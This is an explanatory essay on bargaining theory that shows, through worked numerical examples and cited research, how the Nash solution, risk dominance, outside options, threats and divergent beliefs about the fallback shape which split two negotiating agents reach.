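# How the outcome selected in a bargaining game depends on how each agent models the game

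## What does an agent decide when it models a negotiation as a game?

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Bargaining theory is the part of it that deals with parties who can all gain from an agreement but who want different ones, such as an employer and a union setting a wage, or two states negotiating over trade. The American mathematician John Nash gave the theory its modern form. His paper *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) considers two individuals who can collaborate "for mutual benefit in more than one way". The difficulty is that many agreements would usually leave both sides better off than no agreement, and the two sides rank those agreements in opposite orders.

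A theory that picks one agreement, or a computer program that negotiates on somebody's behalf, needs a model of the game that specifies the players, the agreements open to them, the payoffs, what each side gets if talks fail, and what each side believes. The facts of the case do not settle all of this, so whoever writes the model has to decide the rest. Rubinstein (1991), in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, argued that a good model describes the relevant factors as the decision makers perceive them, which need not match the physical rules of the world. If so, two negotiators who see the same talks differently are in effect playing different games.

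An agent is anyone or anything that makes choices, such as a person, a firm or a program. In one example, two agents, A and B, have to divide 100 units of money. If they don't reach a deal, A can get 40 units elsewhere and B gets nothing.

A payoff is a number that measures how much a player values an outcome. Game theorists usually take it from a utility function, in which the utility of a gamble is the average of the utilities of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities. In Nash's example, Mr. Smith will get either a Buick or a Cadillac, depending on a coin toss, and the utility of that prospect is halfway between the utilities of the two cars. A and B have linear payoffs, meaning that each extra unit of money is worth as much to them as the one before. Each is therefore indifferent between 50 units for certain and an even chance of 100 or nothing, and each one's share of the money can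 be used as the payoff.

### Why there are so many stable agreements

The simplest game for this division is the demand game, which Nash introduced in 1953. Both sides name a share at the same time. If the shares add up to 100 or less, each side receives what it named. If they add up to more, each side gets its fallback, for now 40 for A and 0 for B. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) includes among its games a version with 100 tokens, in which both players get zero if their demands total more than 100.

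A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. Suppose A demands 60 and B demands 40. If A raises its demand to 61, the demands exceed 100, the deal fails and A gets its fallback of 40. If A lowers its demand to 59, it gets 59. B gets 0 if it asks for more and 39 if it asks for 39. So 60–40 is an equilibrium. The same reasoning applies to 45–55, 90–10 and every other exact division that gives A at least 40. In whole units, there are 61 such equilibria.

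The unanimity game is stricter. *Unanimity Games and Pareto Optimality* (Kalai and Samet, 1985) studies a version in which each player names a state from a list that includes the status quo. The named state takes effect only if all players name the same one; otherwise the status quo stays. The paper allows several attempts, but the simplest version has only one. In that version, if A and B both name "60 for A, 40 for B", neither can gain by naming something else, because the status quo would then stay. Any agreement that both sides prefer to the status quo is therefore an equilibrium here too.

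Requiring efficiency rules out some equilibria, but none of the 61 that divide the 100 units exactly. An agreement is efficient if no other available agreement makes one side better off without making the other worse off, and every exact division meets this test. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) note in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* that the demand game also has equilibria that end in disagreement, which are inefficient. For example, if A and B both demand 100, neither gains by lowering its demand alone. A would have to demand 0 to get a deal, and it would rather keep its 40.

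In the survey *Strategic Equilibrium* (2002), van Damme sets out the usual argument for Nash equilibrium. A theory of rational play must not defeat itself, so players who know the theory should have no reason to depart from its advice. This argument works only if the theory recommends one strategy to each player. If it only told each player to "play your part in some equilibrium", A could demand 70, its part in 70–30, while B demanded 50, its part in 50–50, and the two demands would be incompatible. Nash called the problem a "troublesome nonuniqueness". The players lack a selection rule, a procedure that picks one equilibrium or one agreement from each game.

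### Two rules that pick the same division

The Nash solution starts from conditions that a reasonable solution should meet, the first of which is efficiency. If swapping the players leaves the set of possible gains unchanged, both should gain the same amount. If the parties would settle on some agreement, they should still settle on it when other agreements become unavailable. Nash also uses utility functions that stay equally valid after multiplying by a positive number or adding a constant, so the solution should not depend on which version an analyst writes down.

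These conditions leave only one candidate. Write a and b for the payoffs that an agreement gives to A and B, and s and t for their payoffs if there is no agreement; the pair (s, t) is the disagreement point. The Nash solution is the agreement that maximises

(a − s) × (b − t)

among those that leave neither side below its disagreement payoff.

The proof scales utility so that the product-maximising agreement gives each side a gain of 1. No available agreement can then have gains that sum to more than 2, because some lottery between that agreement and (1, 1) would have a product above the maximum of 1. All the available agreements therefore fit inside a large square that is symmetric between the players and has one side along the line where gains sum to 2. If everything in the square were available, efficiency and symmetry would force the choice of (1, 1). Removing the extra agreements should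 not change the choice, so (1, 1) is also the solution of the original problem.

For A and B, with a disagreement point of (40, 0), the product of gains is 30 × 30 = 900 at 70–30 and 800 at both 60–40 and 80–20. The solution is 70–30, where each side gains 30 over its fallback. Nash noted that the two sides always make the same money profit when utility is linear in money and they can pay each other.

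A sceptic may ask why actual bargainers would respect such abstract conditions. Nash (1950), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, offered a second derivation that models the negotiation itself as a noncooperative game, in which no joint authority chooses for the players. In the demand game, suppose the players are slightly unsure which pairs of demands are compatible, and share the same estimate. Binmore and colleagues show that as this uncertainty shrinks, the equilibria in which agreement remains possible converge on the Nash solution.

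The economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten (1988), in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*, proposed criteria for selecting one equilibrium of any noncooperative game. One criterion is risk dominance, which compares two equilibria and selects the one that is safer when the players are unsure which will be played. In a game with two players and two strategies each, a player's deviation loss is what it loses by deviating from an equilibrium when the other player does not. The equilibrium with the larger product of the two players' deviation losses risk-dominates the other.

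Suppose A and B play the unanimity game and only 70–30 and 50–50 are in contention. The payoffs, A's first, are these:

| | B names 70–30 | B names 50–50 |
|---|---|---|
| A names 70–30 | 70, 30 | 40, 0 |
| A names 50–50 | 40, 0 | 50, 50 |

If A alone abandons 70–30, its payoff falls from 70 to 40, a loss of 30. B would also lose 30 by abandoning it alone, so the product of their losses is 900. For 50–50, A would lose 10 and B would lose 50, so the product is 500. The 70–30 division is risk-dominant because its product is larger.

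The product of losses measures safety because it reflects how confident the agents must be that they will name the same split. Naming 70–30 is A's better choice only if A puts more than a 1 in 4 chance on B naming it too. B, who does better under 50–50, needs to put more than a 5 in 8 chance on A naming 70–30. These thresholds add up to 7/8, while those for 50–50 are 3/4 for A and 3/8 for B, which add up to 9/8. According to van Damme, the equilibrium with the smaller sum of thresholds always has the larger product of losses, so risk dominance selects the equilibrium that requires less confidence overall.

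The two products in the example, 900 and 500, are the same numbers that go into Nash's formula. This is no accident. In the unanimity game a lone deviation always leads to the fallback, so a player's deviation loss is simply its gain over the disagreement point. Harsanyi and Selten concluded that the Nash solution risk-dominates every other efficient equilibrium of the unanimity game. The demand game is messier, because a player who lowers its demand still gets a deal. If A retreats from 70–30 by demanding 50, it loses 20 and not 30. The products become 600 and 200. They differ by 400, though, exactly as 900 and 500 do, and Kamijo (2023), in *A note on the risk dominance of the Nash demand game*, proved that this equality holds in general. So the Nash solution is risk-dominant in the demand game as well, for a very wide class of utility functions, provided only one agreement has the highest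 product. (In other games risk dominance can run in a circle, with no equilibrium beating all the rest.)

An agent that trusts Nash's conditions and an agent that compares risks will both aim for 70–30 if they apply their rules to the same numbers.

### What the agent has to fill in

To choose the numbers in its model, an agent first has to decide what the fallback is, because "no agreement" can mean several things. Binmore and colleagues distinguish a player who leaves to take the best opportunity elsewhere, an outside event that breaks off the talks, and talks that never end. A's 40 units are clearly a payoff from leaving. Whether they also belong in the disagreement point is a matter of judgement, and the choice changes the outcome, since Nash's formula gives a 50–50 split if the disagreement point is (0, 0) instead of (40, 0).

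The agent must also decide what the other agent believes. Nash assumed that each bargainer fully knows the other's tastes. In practice, B may never have heard of the 40 units, or may have heard of them but doubt what it heard, and A may be unsure which.

The agent must also decide whether payoffs are linear in money for both sides, and whether it makes sense to say that a unit of utility is worth as much to B as to A. A rule that equalises gains needs that comparison, but the Nash solution does not.

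An agent decides which agreements count as available. Nash counted a lottery between two agreements as an agreement, but an agent working from a fixed menu would not. The smallest unit of money can also matter. In a game Binmore and colleagues consider, two equally patient players take turns making offers over how to divide a dollar, and delay reduces both players' payoffs. If they can divide the dollar as finely as they like, there is one credible equilibrium. If they can only divide it into whole cents, and a round of delay reduces a payoff by less than one per cent, any division can be the outcome of a credible equilibrium.

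Finally, an agent decides whether to include presentation and labels in its model. A program may read the problem as "how much do you demand?" or as "how much do you offer?", and one option may be named "equal split" or listed first. Neither Nash's formula nor the product of deviation losses has a term for these features. Harsanyi and Selten wanted the solution to depend only on the game's mathematical structure. But an agent that pays attention to names has a different model from one that removes them, even if all the payoffs are the same.

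### The same rule, two models

Suppose that A and B both use the Nash solution and differ only about the disagreement point. One possible model has (40, 0), the other (0, 0). Whatever the models contain, A can in fact still collect its 40 if the talks fail. There are four combinations:

| A's model | B's model | A demands | B demands | Total | Demand game pays | Unanimity game pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
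| (40, 0) | (40, 0) | 70 | 30 | 100 | 70, 30 | 70, 30 |
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
| (40, 0) | (0, 0) | 70 | 50 | 120 | 40, 0 | 40, 0 |
| (0, 0) | (40, 0) | 50 | 30 | 80 | 50, 30 | 40, 0 |

In the third row, the demands are incompatible. Each agent has applied the rule correctly and would call its own demand reasonable, yet B gets nothing and the pair together lose 60 units. In the fourth row, both agents make modest demands. In the demand game, they reach a deal but leave 20 units unclaimed. In the unanimity game, the talks collapse because A names 50–50 and B names 70–30, even though each was ready to take less than the other would have given.

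In the second row, A and B both leave out the 40 units. Even if that is a mistake, they still divide everything, so for avoiding waste it matters more that their models match than that the models are right.

An agent that suspects a mismatch can hedge, but only up to a point. Suppose A thinks B will demand either 30 or 50. Demanding 50 is safe for A, but demanding 70 has a higher average payoff if the chance that B demands 30 is above one in three. B, unsure whether A will demand 50 or 70, does better on average by demanding 50 instead of 30 if the chance that A demands 50 is above three in five. If A puts its chance at one half and B puts its chance at two thirds, both make the higher demand and the deal fails. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes the same trade-off between a more favourable demand and the risk of refusal. It concludes that general advances in AI may not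 remove such failures by default, because the failures come from strategic incentives, not a lack of ability.

In the example, a smarter B could compute the Nash solution faster, but it could not compute whether A has counted the 40 units. B could ask, but A would gain from answering "yes, and they are worth 60 to me" whether or not that was true, and B knows this. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) raises a further problem. Agents trained separately may bring incompatible norms for settling a bargain, so we cannot assume that they share a rule, as A and B do in the table.

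## How does the choice of disagreement point change the selected split?

When payoffs are linear, the Nash solution comes down to a short formula. Let s be A's disagreement payoff and t be B's. Once each side has its fallback, an exact division of the 100 units leaves 100 − s − t to share. The two gains always add up to that amount, and the product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal. Each side therefore gains half of the remainder, and A's share is

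s + (100 − s − t)/2 = (100 + s − t)/2

Raising A's fallback by one unit moves half a unit from B to A. Only the difference between the two fallbacks affects the split, so (40, 0) and (60, 20) both give 70–30. An agent that sets its own fallback 20 units too high will ask for 10 units too much.

The formula does not determine s and t. A can get 40 units elsewhere, but whether s should be 40 depends on how and when A would get them.

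### Three models of A's 40 units

In the first model, A receives 40 and B receives nothing as soon as they fail to agree, as in the demand game. The disagreement point is therefore (40, 0), and the selected split gives A 70. Bargaining theorists call this "split the difference".

Suppose instead that A and B take turns making offers. Each round of delay makes any deal worth 1 per cent less to both of them, and A may leave and collect its 40 whenever it has just refused an offer. Let x be the share the proposer would get if A could not leave. A player who refuses an offer can propose in the next round and get x, which is worth 0.99x now. The proposer must therefore offer 0.99x and can keep the rest, so x + 0.99x = 100. This gives the proposer about 50.25 and the other player about 49.75.

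After refusing an offer, A can leave with the 40 or stay and get about 50. It would rather stay, and B knows this, so the threat to leave is empty and B has no reason to offer more because of it. As the rounds get shorter, the split approaches 50–50. If A could get 60 elsewhere, the threat would be real, and B would have to offer 60 and keep 40. In their survey, Binmore and colleagues give these outcomes as the only equilibrium without empty threats in each case, provided that the two sides' alternatives are together worth less than what they are dividing. The general rule, often called the outside-option principle or "deal me out", is that an alternative affects the split only if its owner would otherwise use it.

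This result depends on when A can leave. In the version above, A can leave only after hearing an offer from B, so B always has a last chance to persuade A to stay. The survey also describes a variant by the economist Avner Shaked in which a player can leave just after the other side refuses its offer, as a trader on the telephone might, and so can present that offer as final. Shaked found some equilibria in which the other side believes the offer is final and others in which it does not, so the split is no longer unique.

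Harsanyi and Selten treated the alternative in a third way. Van Damme reports that if A can get a fraction α of the total elsewhere, their solution gives A the larger of √α and one half. With α = 0.4, √α is about 0.63, so A gets about 63. Their model is a unanimity game, but it differs from the one in which 70–30 was risk-dominant, where A collected 40 whenever the two named splits did not match. Here A has to choose its 40 instead of naming a split, and if it names a split that B does not name, it gets nothing.

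The square root comes from B's side of the problem. B gains from naming a split only if A names it too, and A will give up a certain 40 only if it is confident enough that B will name the same split. For 50–50, A must be at least 80 per cent confident (40/50). Harsanyi and Selten treat every level of confidence as equally likely, so B puts the chance that A is confident enough at 20 per cent, and naming 50–50 is worth 0.2 × 50 = 10 to B. Naming 70–30 is worth about 12.9, and naming 63–37 about 13.5, the most of any split.

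Binmore and colleagues called it "worrying" that Harsanyi and Selten reached such different conclusions about outside options, although they added that the two models are not strictly comparable. The gap is wide for most alternatives A might have:

| A's alternative | A's share if it is the disagreement point | A's share if it is an option to leave, with alternating offers | A's share in the Harsanyi–Selten solution |
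|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| 40 | 70 | 50 | 63 |
| 60 | 80 | 60 | 77 |
| 80 | 90 | 80 | 89 |

Two agents who know the same facts can therefore still make the mismatched claims of 70 and 50 described earlier, if A treats the 40 as a disagreement payoff and B treats it as an option to leave. If they swap models, 20 units go unclaimed. If A instead uses the Harsanyi–Selten solution, it demands 63, which fails against a B that claims 50 and leaves 7 units unclaimed against a B that claims 30.

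The deal fails whenever A's model gives A more than B's model gives A. If each side leans towards the model that suits it, A will prefer the one with the disagreement point and B the one with the option to leave, so the deal will fail. More disclosure wouldn't help, since neither side is hiding anything.

### Stalled talks, broken-off talks and the option to leave

The right model depends on what pushes the two sides to settle. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) compares two versions of alternating offers, one in which the parties settle because they are impatient and another in which they settle because talks might break down. As either pressure becomes very small, the outcome approaches the Nash solution, with a different disagreement point in each version.

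In the model with a risk of breakdown, each refusal carries a 10 per cent chance that an outside event ends the talks, leaving A with 40 and B with nothing. There are 60 units to share above these fallbacks. The proposer takes a gain g and must leave the other side 0.9g, so g is about 31.6. A gets 71.6 when it makes the offer and 68.4 when B does. With a 1 per cent chance of breakdown, the two figures are 70.15 and 69.85. As the chance of breakdown approaches zero, both figures approach 70. The 40 belongs in the disagreement point in this model because every refusal by A carries some chance of ending with 40, which makes refusing more attractive than if A had nothing to fall back on. An option to leave that A would never choose to use does not change the value of refusing.

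When impatience pushes the two sides to settle, the disagreement point should be the payoffs they receive while talks are stalled. Suppose A is a union and B a firm, and they are dividing 100 units a month. If A's members earn 40 a month from temporary work during a strike and the firm earns nothing, the disagreement point is (40, 0) and the split is 70–30. If the members could earn that 40 only by quitting for good, the split is 50–50, because quitting would leave them worse off than settling for 50. According to the survey by Binmore and colleagues, economists who model wage talks commonly ignore timing and put the payoffs from quitting into the disagreement point.

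Real talks often involve both pressures, and the survey gives a formula for this case. Suppose that A gets nothing while talks are stalled and 40 if they break down. Both sides discount the future at a rate ρ, and breakdown occurs at a rate λ. A's disagreement payoff is then

40 × λ/(λ + ρ)

With a breakdown rate of 3 per cent a month and a discount rate of 1 per cent, A's disagreement payoff is 30, and A gets 65. With the two rates swapped, the payoff is 10 and A gets 55. So two agents who agree about the kind of negotiation they are in can still demand different shares if they disagree about how likely the talks are to collapse.

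Patience also affects the split. If neither side has a fallback and impatience is the only pressure to agree, each side's share is inversely proportional to its discount rate, so A gets two thirds when its rate is half of B's. An agent that looks only at the disagreement point would predict 50–50.

Alternatives can also work as constraints when more than two parties bargain. In a three-way negotiation, two parties may be able to make a deal without the third. Ray and Vohra (2024), in *Nash Bargaining with Coalitional Threats*, conclude from a set of axioms that the value of such a deal should not be subtracted from payoffs as disagreement payoffs are. The possible deal only rules out agreements that give the pair less than it could get by itself. Suppose three parties are dividing 120 units, each with a fallback of zero. The Nash solution gives 40 to each. If two of them could get 60 by themselves,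 the split stays the same because they already get 80 between them. If they could get 90, they receive 45 each and the third party gets 30.

### What people do with an outside option

In *An Outside Option Experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) tested two ways of handling alternatives. They described the usual practice of treating outside options as disagreement payoffs, split the difference, as naive. Their own analysis, deal me out, predicted that an outside option would not affect the final deal unless a bargainer would otherwise take it. The experiment favoured deal me out. In the example of A and B, split the difference predicts 70 for A and deal me out predicts 50. If A's alternative were 60, the predictions would be 80 and 60.

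People may also split equally simply because they think of half each as normal. Anbarci and Feltovich (2017) studied this norm in the demand game and in unstructured negotiation. Their subjects earned their disagreement payoffs rather than being assigned them, and about a quarter of the time one side's disagreement payoff was more than half of the total. The subjects responded less to their bargaining position than theory predicts.

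In the demand game, players get their fallbacks automatically if they fail to agree, so the outside-option principle cannot explain a weak response to the fallback there. The 50–50 norm is a better candidate. It also makes the earlier result harder to interpret, because the norm and the principle both predict 50–50 when the fallback is 40. Fallbacks above half distinguish them better. If the other person can get 60 elsewhere, someone who follows the norm will offer 50 and lose the deal, while someone who follows the principle will offer 60.

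Further support for the principle comes from an experiment in *Honesty and Informal Agreements*. Two players may informally agree on how they will play a game, but breaking the agreement carries no material penalty, so keeping one's word can mean giving up a tempting gain. The experiment compared four predictions, two based on split the difference and two on deal me out. They also differed in whether the temptation affected the predicted deal or only the willingness to make one. A version of deal me out did best.

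An outside option can matter even when both players could do better by agreeing. In *Hard Bargains and Lost Opportunities*, Binmore, Proulx and colleagues (1995) examined a game in which one player claims a share while the other simultaneously claims a share or opts out for a fixed payment. If the second player opts out, the first gets nothing. If both make claims, each gets their claim plus half of anything left over when the claims are compatible, and nothing when they aren't.

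Let A be the player who can opt out for 40, and suppose B will claim either 50 or 70. A's best claim is 50, which gives A 50 if B claims 50 and nothing if B claims 70. A should therefore opt out unless it thinks B is at least 80 per cent likely to claim 50. Under alternating offers, A could hear B's offer before deciding whether to opt out, and the option of taking 40 would have made no difference.

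### Threats that set the fallback

So far the disagreement point has been fixed in advance, but in his 1953 paper Nash let the players determine it. Each side first announces a threat, a strategy it must carry out if there is no deal. The payoffs from playing the two threats against each other are the disagreement point. The players then bargain in his demand game with slight uncertainty, which leads to the Nash solution.

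When the players can transfer payoffs one for one, A's share depends on s − t, the difference between their fallbacks. A wants this difference to be as large as possible and B wants it as small as possible, so the choice of threats is a zero-sum contest. That contest has a definite solution even when the underlying game has many equilibria.

*Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (2011) works through this game, in which the first player chooses a row and the second chooses a column:

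| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 120, 40 | 240, 200 |
| Bottom | 600, 80 | 300, 100 |

The players get the largest total payoff, 680, by playing bottom and left. How they should share it depends on the first player's payoff minus the second's at the disagreement point. This gap is 80 or 40 in the top row and 520 or 200 in the bottom row, so the first player should threaten bottom, and the second should then threaten right. The disagreement point is (300, 100), which leaves 280 units to share equally, so the agreement pays 440 and 240. To reach this split, they play bottom and left, and the first player gives 160 of its 600 to the second.

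The paper reaches the same answer by splitting the game into two parts. In the cooperative part, each player receives half of the total payoff, which is at most 340 each. In the competitive part, each receives half of the difference between their own payoff and the other player's, and best play gives the first player 100 and the second −100. Adding the two parts gives the first player 440 and the second 240. This result is called the coco value, short for "cooperative-competitive".

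According to *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2013), all the major solutions with variable threats coincide in two-player games with complete information and transferable payoffs. These include solutions by Nash, Harsanyi, Selten and Raiffa. Agents using different solutions from this group would therefore agree on the split in such games, but they would still disagree with an agent that ignored threats.

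Suppose B could spend 10 units of its own to cut A's alternative from 40 to 10. If B commits to doing this if talks fail, the disagreement point moves from (40, 0) to (10, −10), and A's share falls from 70 to 60. The threat helps B because it would hurt A more than B. If A's model does not include the threat, A will still claim 70 while B claims 40. These claims total 110, more than the 100 available, so the deal fails, B carries out its threat, and their payoffs sum to zero.

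Whether to include the threat depends on whether B can commit to carrying it out. Once the talks have failed, B has no reason to spend 10 units on damaging A. Binmore and colleagues stress in their survey that Nash's result needs binding threats, and they share the economist Thomas Schelling's doubts about how often people can make them. In *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce (2015) gave the two-stage game what they consider a firmer foundation by developing a suggestion about equilibrium selection that Nash had made but not pursued. They then applied similar reasoning to players who meet repeatedly and can sign contracts, and they argue that enforcing threats is much less of a problem in that setting.

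Some people object to Nash's solution even when threats are enforceable, because it rewards players for finding more damaging fallbacks. In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, the pseudonymous forum writer Diffractor looked for "kinder" fallback points that would make the outcome depend less on threats, and offered several possibilities but treated the problem as open. An agent that adopted such a rule would have a different disagreement point from one that used Nash's, even if both had the same payoff table.

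### Fallbacks that change with the stakes

A single disagreement point describes what happens if the parties agree on nothing, but parties often settle part of a dispute and fight over the rest. *A theory of agreements in the shadow of conflict* (Esteban and Sákovics, 2008) replaces the point with a disagreement function, which gives the outcome of a conflict for each set of payoffs that might be at stake.

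In one example, two siblings are dividing an inheritance of ten euros. If they go to court over all of it, they lose seven euros to costs such as lawyers' fees, the stronger sibling gets two euros, and the weaker sibling gets one. Neither would accept less than this, so they can safely agree to split the first three euros this way. That leaves seven in dispute. A fight over those would waste four and again give the stronger sibling two and the weaker sibling one, so any deal must give them at least four and two in total. They can repeat the argument until nothing is left. The final division is 20/3 and 10/3 euros, or about 6.67 and 3.33.

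In the same case, the Nash solution instead starts from the disagreement point (2, 1) and divides the other seven euros equally, giving 5.5 and 4.5. Esteban and Sákovics object that the siblings' relative strength then affects the fallback but not how they share the surplus. Their own solution rests on one axiom, that removing agreements some player would reject in favour of conflict should not affect the outcome. Removing those agreements doesn't move the disagreement point in an ordinary bargaining problem, but it does when there is a disagreement function. The axiom then applies again to each smaller problem.

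This works only if conflict does not destroy everything that is left to share. If the 40 units are a payment from somebody else, a dispute over the remaining 60 would bring A nothing extra, so the process stops after one step, having established only that A must get at least 40. But suppose A could seize 40 of the disputed 100 units, with the rest lost, and could always seize 40 per cent of whatever remained. A would secure 40, then 24 of the remaining 60, then 14.4 of the remaining 36. If repeated without end, the process gives A all 100 units, even though the disagreement point is (40, 0) in both cases.

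Esteban and Sákovics argue that the modeller can't choose the disagreement function, because it describes a real conflict. An agent would still have to estimate it, which would require knowing how the conflict would turn out at every level of the stakes, including many at which no conflict has ever occurred.

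## What happens when the two sides hold different beliefs about the fallback?

The fallback in a model is often a forecast of something like a court ruling or a strike, and the two sides may forecast it differently. Suppose that a court will divide the 100 units if A and B do not settle, and that a trial would cost each of them 5 units. A expects the court to award it 70, while B expects to get 50. A will therefore refuse any settlement that pays it less than 65, and B will refuse less than 45. These minimums add up to 110, so no division of the 100 units is acceptable to both.

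Talks fail whenever the two expected fallbacks, each estimated by the side that would receive it, add up to more than the total. Here it makes no difference whether the fallback belongs in the disagreement point or counts as an option to leave, because nobody will accept less than they expect to get without a deal. The economist Muhamet Yildiz (2010), in *Bargaining with Optimism*, gives the condition for a lawsuit over a fixed sum J. If A is the plaintiff, no settlement is possible when

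p − q > (total legal costs)/J

where p is the chance of winning that A gives itself and q is the chance that B gives A. In the example, p is 0.7 and q is 0.5. The difference of 0.2 is larger than the costs, which are 0.1 of the sum. Yildiz calls this difference the level of optimism. It measures only how far apart the two sides are, and one of them may well be right.

The court's rule for dividing the money also affects whether the two sides settle. Suppose they are disputing 100 units, each thinks the evidence favours it by 60 to 40, and a trial costs each of them 12 units. If the court divides the money in proportion to the evidence, each side expects 60 and will accept 48, so they can settle. If the winner takes everything, each side expects 100 and demands at least 88, so they cannot. Yildiz reports that Andreoni and Madoff found, both in theory and in an experiment, that winner-take-all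 rules magnify optimism and make settlement less likely.

The two sides may fail to settle even when a settlement is possible. Suppose A expects an award of 55 and B expects 50, with costs of 5 each again. Their minimum demands are 50 and 45, which leaves 5 units to share. But if A uses its own forecast for both fallbacks, it gets a disagreement point of (50, 40), and the Nash solution gives it 55. B's forecast gives (45, 45), so B claims 50. The claims total 105, so the deal fails. With equal costs, any optimism has this result. If each side instead used the other's forecast for the other's fallback, both would arrive at (50, 45) and split the money 52.5 to 47.5. A would need to know B's forecast to do this, but would not need to agree with it.

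### Private information and different priors

A and B might disagree because one of them knows something the other doesn't. Suppose both began by giving A an even chance of winning, and A then found a witness whose testimony raised its estimate to 70 per cent. A and B share a common prior, meaning that they started with the same beliefs and differ only because of private information. If B learns that A's estimate is 70 per cent, and knows that A is being honest, it can infer that A has found good evidence and revise its own estimate.

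Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people have a common prior, and their probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end. B might not believe A's claim of 70 per cent without evidence, but A could produce the witness.

Now suppose there is no witness. Both sides have read the same file, but A started out more confident than B in cases like A's. When B hears A's estimate of 70 per cent, it learns nothing about the case, because it attributes the figure to A's prior belief. A treats B's 50 per cent in the same way. Each can know what the other thinks and why, and neither has a reason to change its estimate. Aumann acknowledged that his theorem might count as evidence against the common prior, since people who respect each other's opinions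 often still disagree.

Nothing guarantees that two people, or two AI systems from different developers, will start from the same prior. Economists usually defend the common prior by arguing that enough shared experience removes disagreement. Yildiz replies that the theorems behind this argument assume endless repetitions of the same experiment, a limited set of possible results, and agreement on what each result means. A lawsuit happens only once, and although A and B could look up how often the judge has sided with defendants, A may think its case is unlike the earlier ones. *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2006) models two people with different priors who see the same endless series of signals, and shows that they may never come to agree if they are unsure how to interpret the signals.

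### How taking a side changes the forecast

Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer tested whether people given the same evidence would make different forecasts. For *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), they used the file of a Texas lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000 after a collision. Subjects drew the role of plaintiff or defendant at random and tried to negotiate a settlement in pairs. Delay cost them money. If they did not settle, the payment was an award set by a real judge who had read the same file. Before negotiating, each subject privately predicted the award, with a bonus for accuracy, and said what settlement would be fair.

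Some pairs learned their roles before reading the file and others afterwards. When pairs learned their roles first, plaintiffs predicted awards about $18,500 higher than defendants did, and 28 per cent of pairs failed to settle. When they read the file first, the gap was about $7,000 and 6 per cent failed to settle. Private information can't explain the difference, because the roles were assigned at random and carried no information about the accident. The subjects seem to have read the evidence in their own favour once they knew their side, which psychologists call self-serving bias.

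Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1998) then reduced the bias by asking subjects to list the weaknesses of their own case. The gap in predictions fell from about $22,000 to less than $5,000, and the share of failed negotiations fell from 35 to 4 per cent. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, describe remedies that did not work. Subjects who read about the bias beforehand were just as biased, though they became better at predicting the other side's forecast. Writing an essay that argued the opponent's case didn't help either.

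The same review covers a field study of pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Each side named the districts it considered comparable, and the unions tended to pick better-paid ones. Strikes were more common where the two lists differed more. The study was not an experiment, and some respondents may have been stating a bargaining position, but the laboratory results are consistent with it. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, found that strikes in a bargaining task lasted longer when the two sides' judgements of fairness were more biased. Stark and Milyavsky note that lawyers, despite their training, are also overconfident on average when they represent a client.

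### Why lasting optimism can produce an immediate deal

*Bargaining Without a Common Prior* (Yildiz, 2003) showed that, in an important class of negotiations, the two sides do not necessarily take longer to settle when they are more optimistic and stay optimistic for longer.

In his model, two players divide a sum that shrinks with each round of delay. In each round, one randomly chosen player makes an offer, and the players may disagree about who is likely to be chosen. Bargaining power comes only from the chance to make offers, so a player who expects to make most of them also expects a good share.

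Suppose first that there are only two rounds. The sum is worth 100 now, 70 in the next round and nothing after that, and each player is certain that they will make the last offer. Whoever makes it can take all 70, so each player expects 70 from waiting. These expectations total 140, which is more than the 100 available now, so the players can't agree in the first round.

Now give the same players four rounds, in which the sum is worth 100, 70, 49 and 34.3. Each is certain of making every remaining offer. The table works backwards from the last round:

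| Round | Sum to divide | Each expects from waiting | Total expected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 34.3 | 0 | 0 | Deal: proposer takes 34.3 |
| 3 | 49 | 34.3 | 68.6 | No deal |
| 2 | 70 | 34.3 | 68.6 | Deal: proposer takes 35.7 |
| 1 | 100 | 35.7 | 71.4 | Deal: proposer takes 64.3 |

The players are as optimistic as possible in every round, yet they settle in the first. Both know that if they don't settle in round 2, they will deadlock in round 3 and have to wait until round 4. So in round 2 neither will accept less than 34.3, and the proposer gains only 1.4 by making the offer. Each player is certain of being that proposer, but the gain is too small to be worth waiting for.

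The general argument is similar. Suppose each round of delay shrinks the amount left to divide by 10 per cent, and measure shares as percentages of whatever is left. Let S be the total that the two players expect in the next round. They settle now if 0.9S is at most 100, so S can be as high as 111. The proposer's prize is 100 − 0.9S. If optimism makes S at least 100, the prize is at most 10. Even if both players are certain of winning it, their expectations for the current round total at most 110. That is below 111, so they would also settle in every earlier round.

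The players can still disagree near the end. But their combined expectations can never exceed twice the sum being divided, and those expectations lose a tenth of their value with each round of waiting, so at this discount rate the players can be deadlocked for at most six rounds in a row. By the immediate-agreement theorem, they settle at the start if they expect to remain optimistic for at least a few rounds longer than that.

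The theorem assumes that the players know each other's beliefs, that they do not change their forecasts as they see who makes the offers, and that their optimism is about their shares of a future agreement. This last assumption excludes the court case at the start of the section. A would collect the court's award without B's consent, so B's stubbornness doesn't reduce what A hopes to get. Yildiz gives a similar example, in which each player is certain of having an alternative worth well over half of the total in the next round. They don't settle, however long the negotiation could last.

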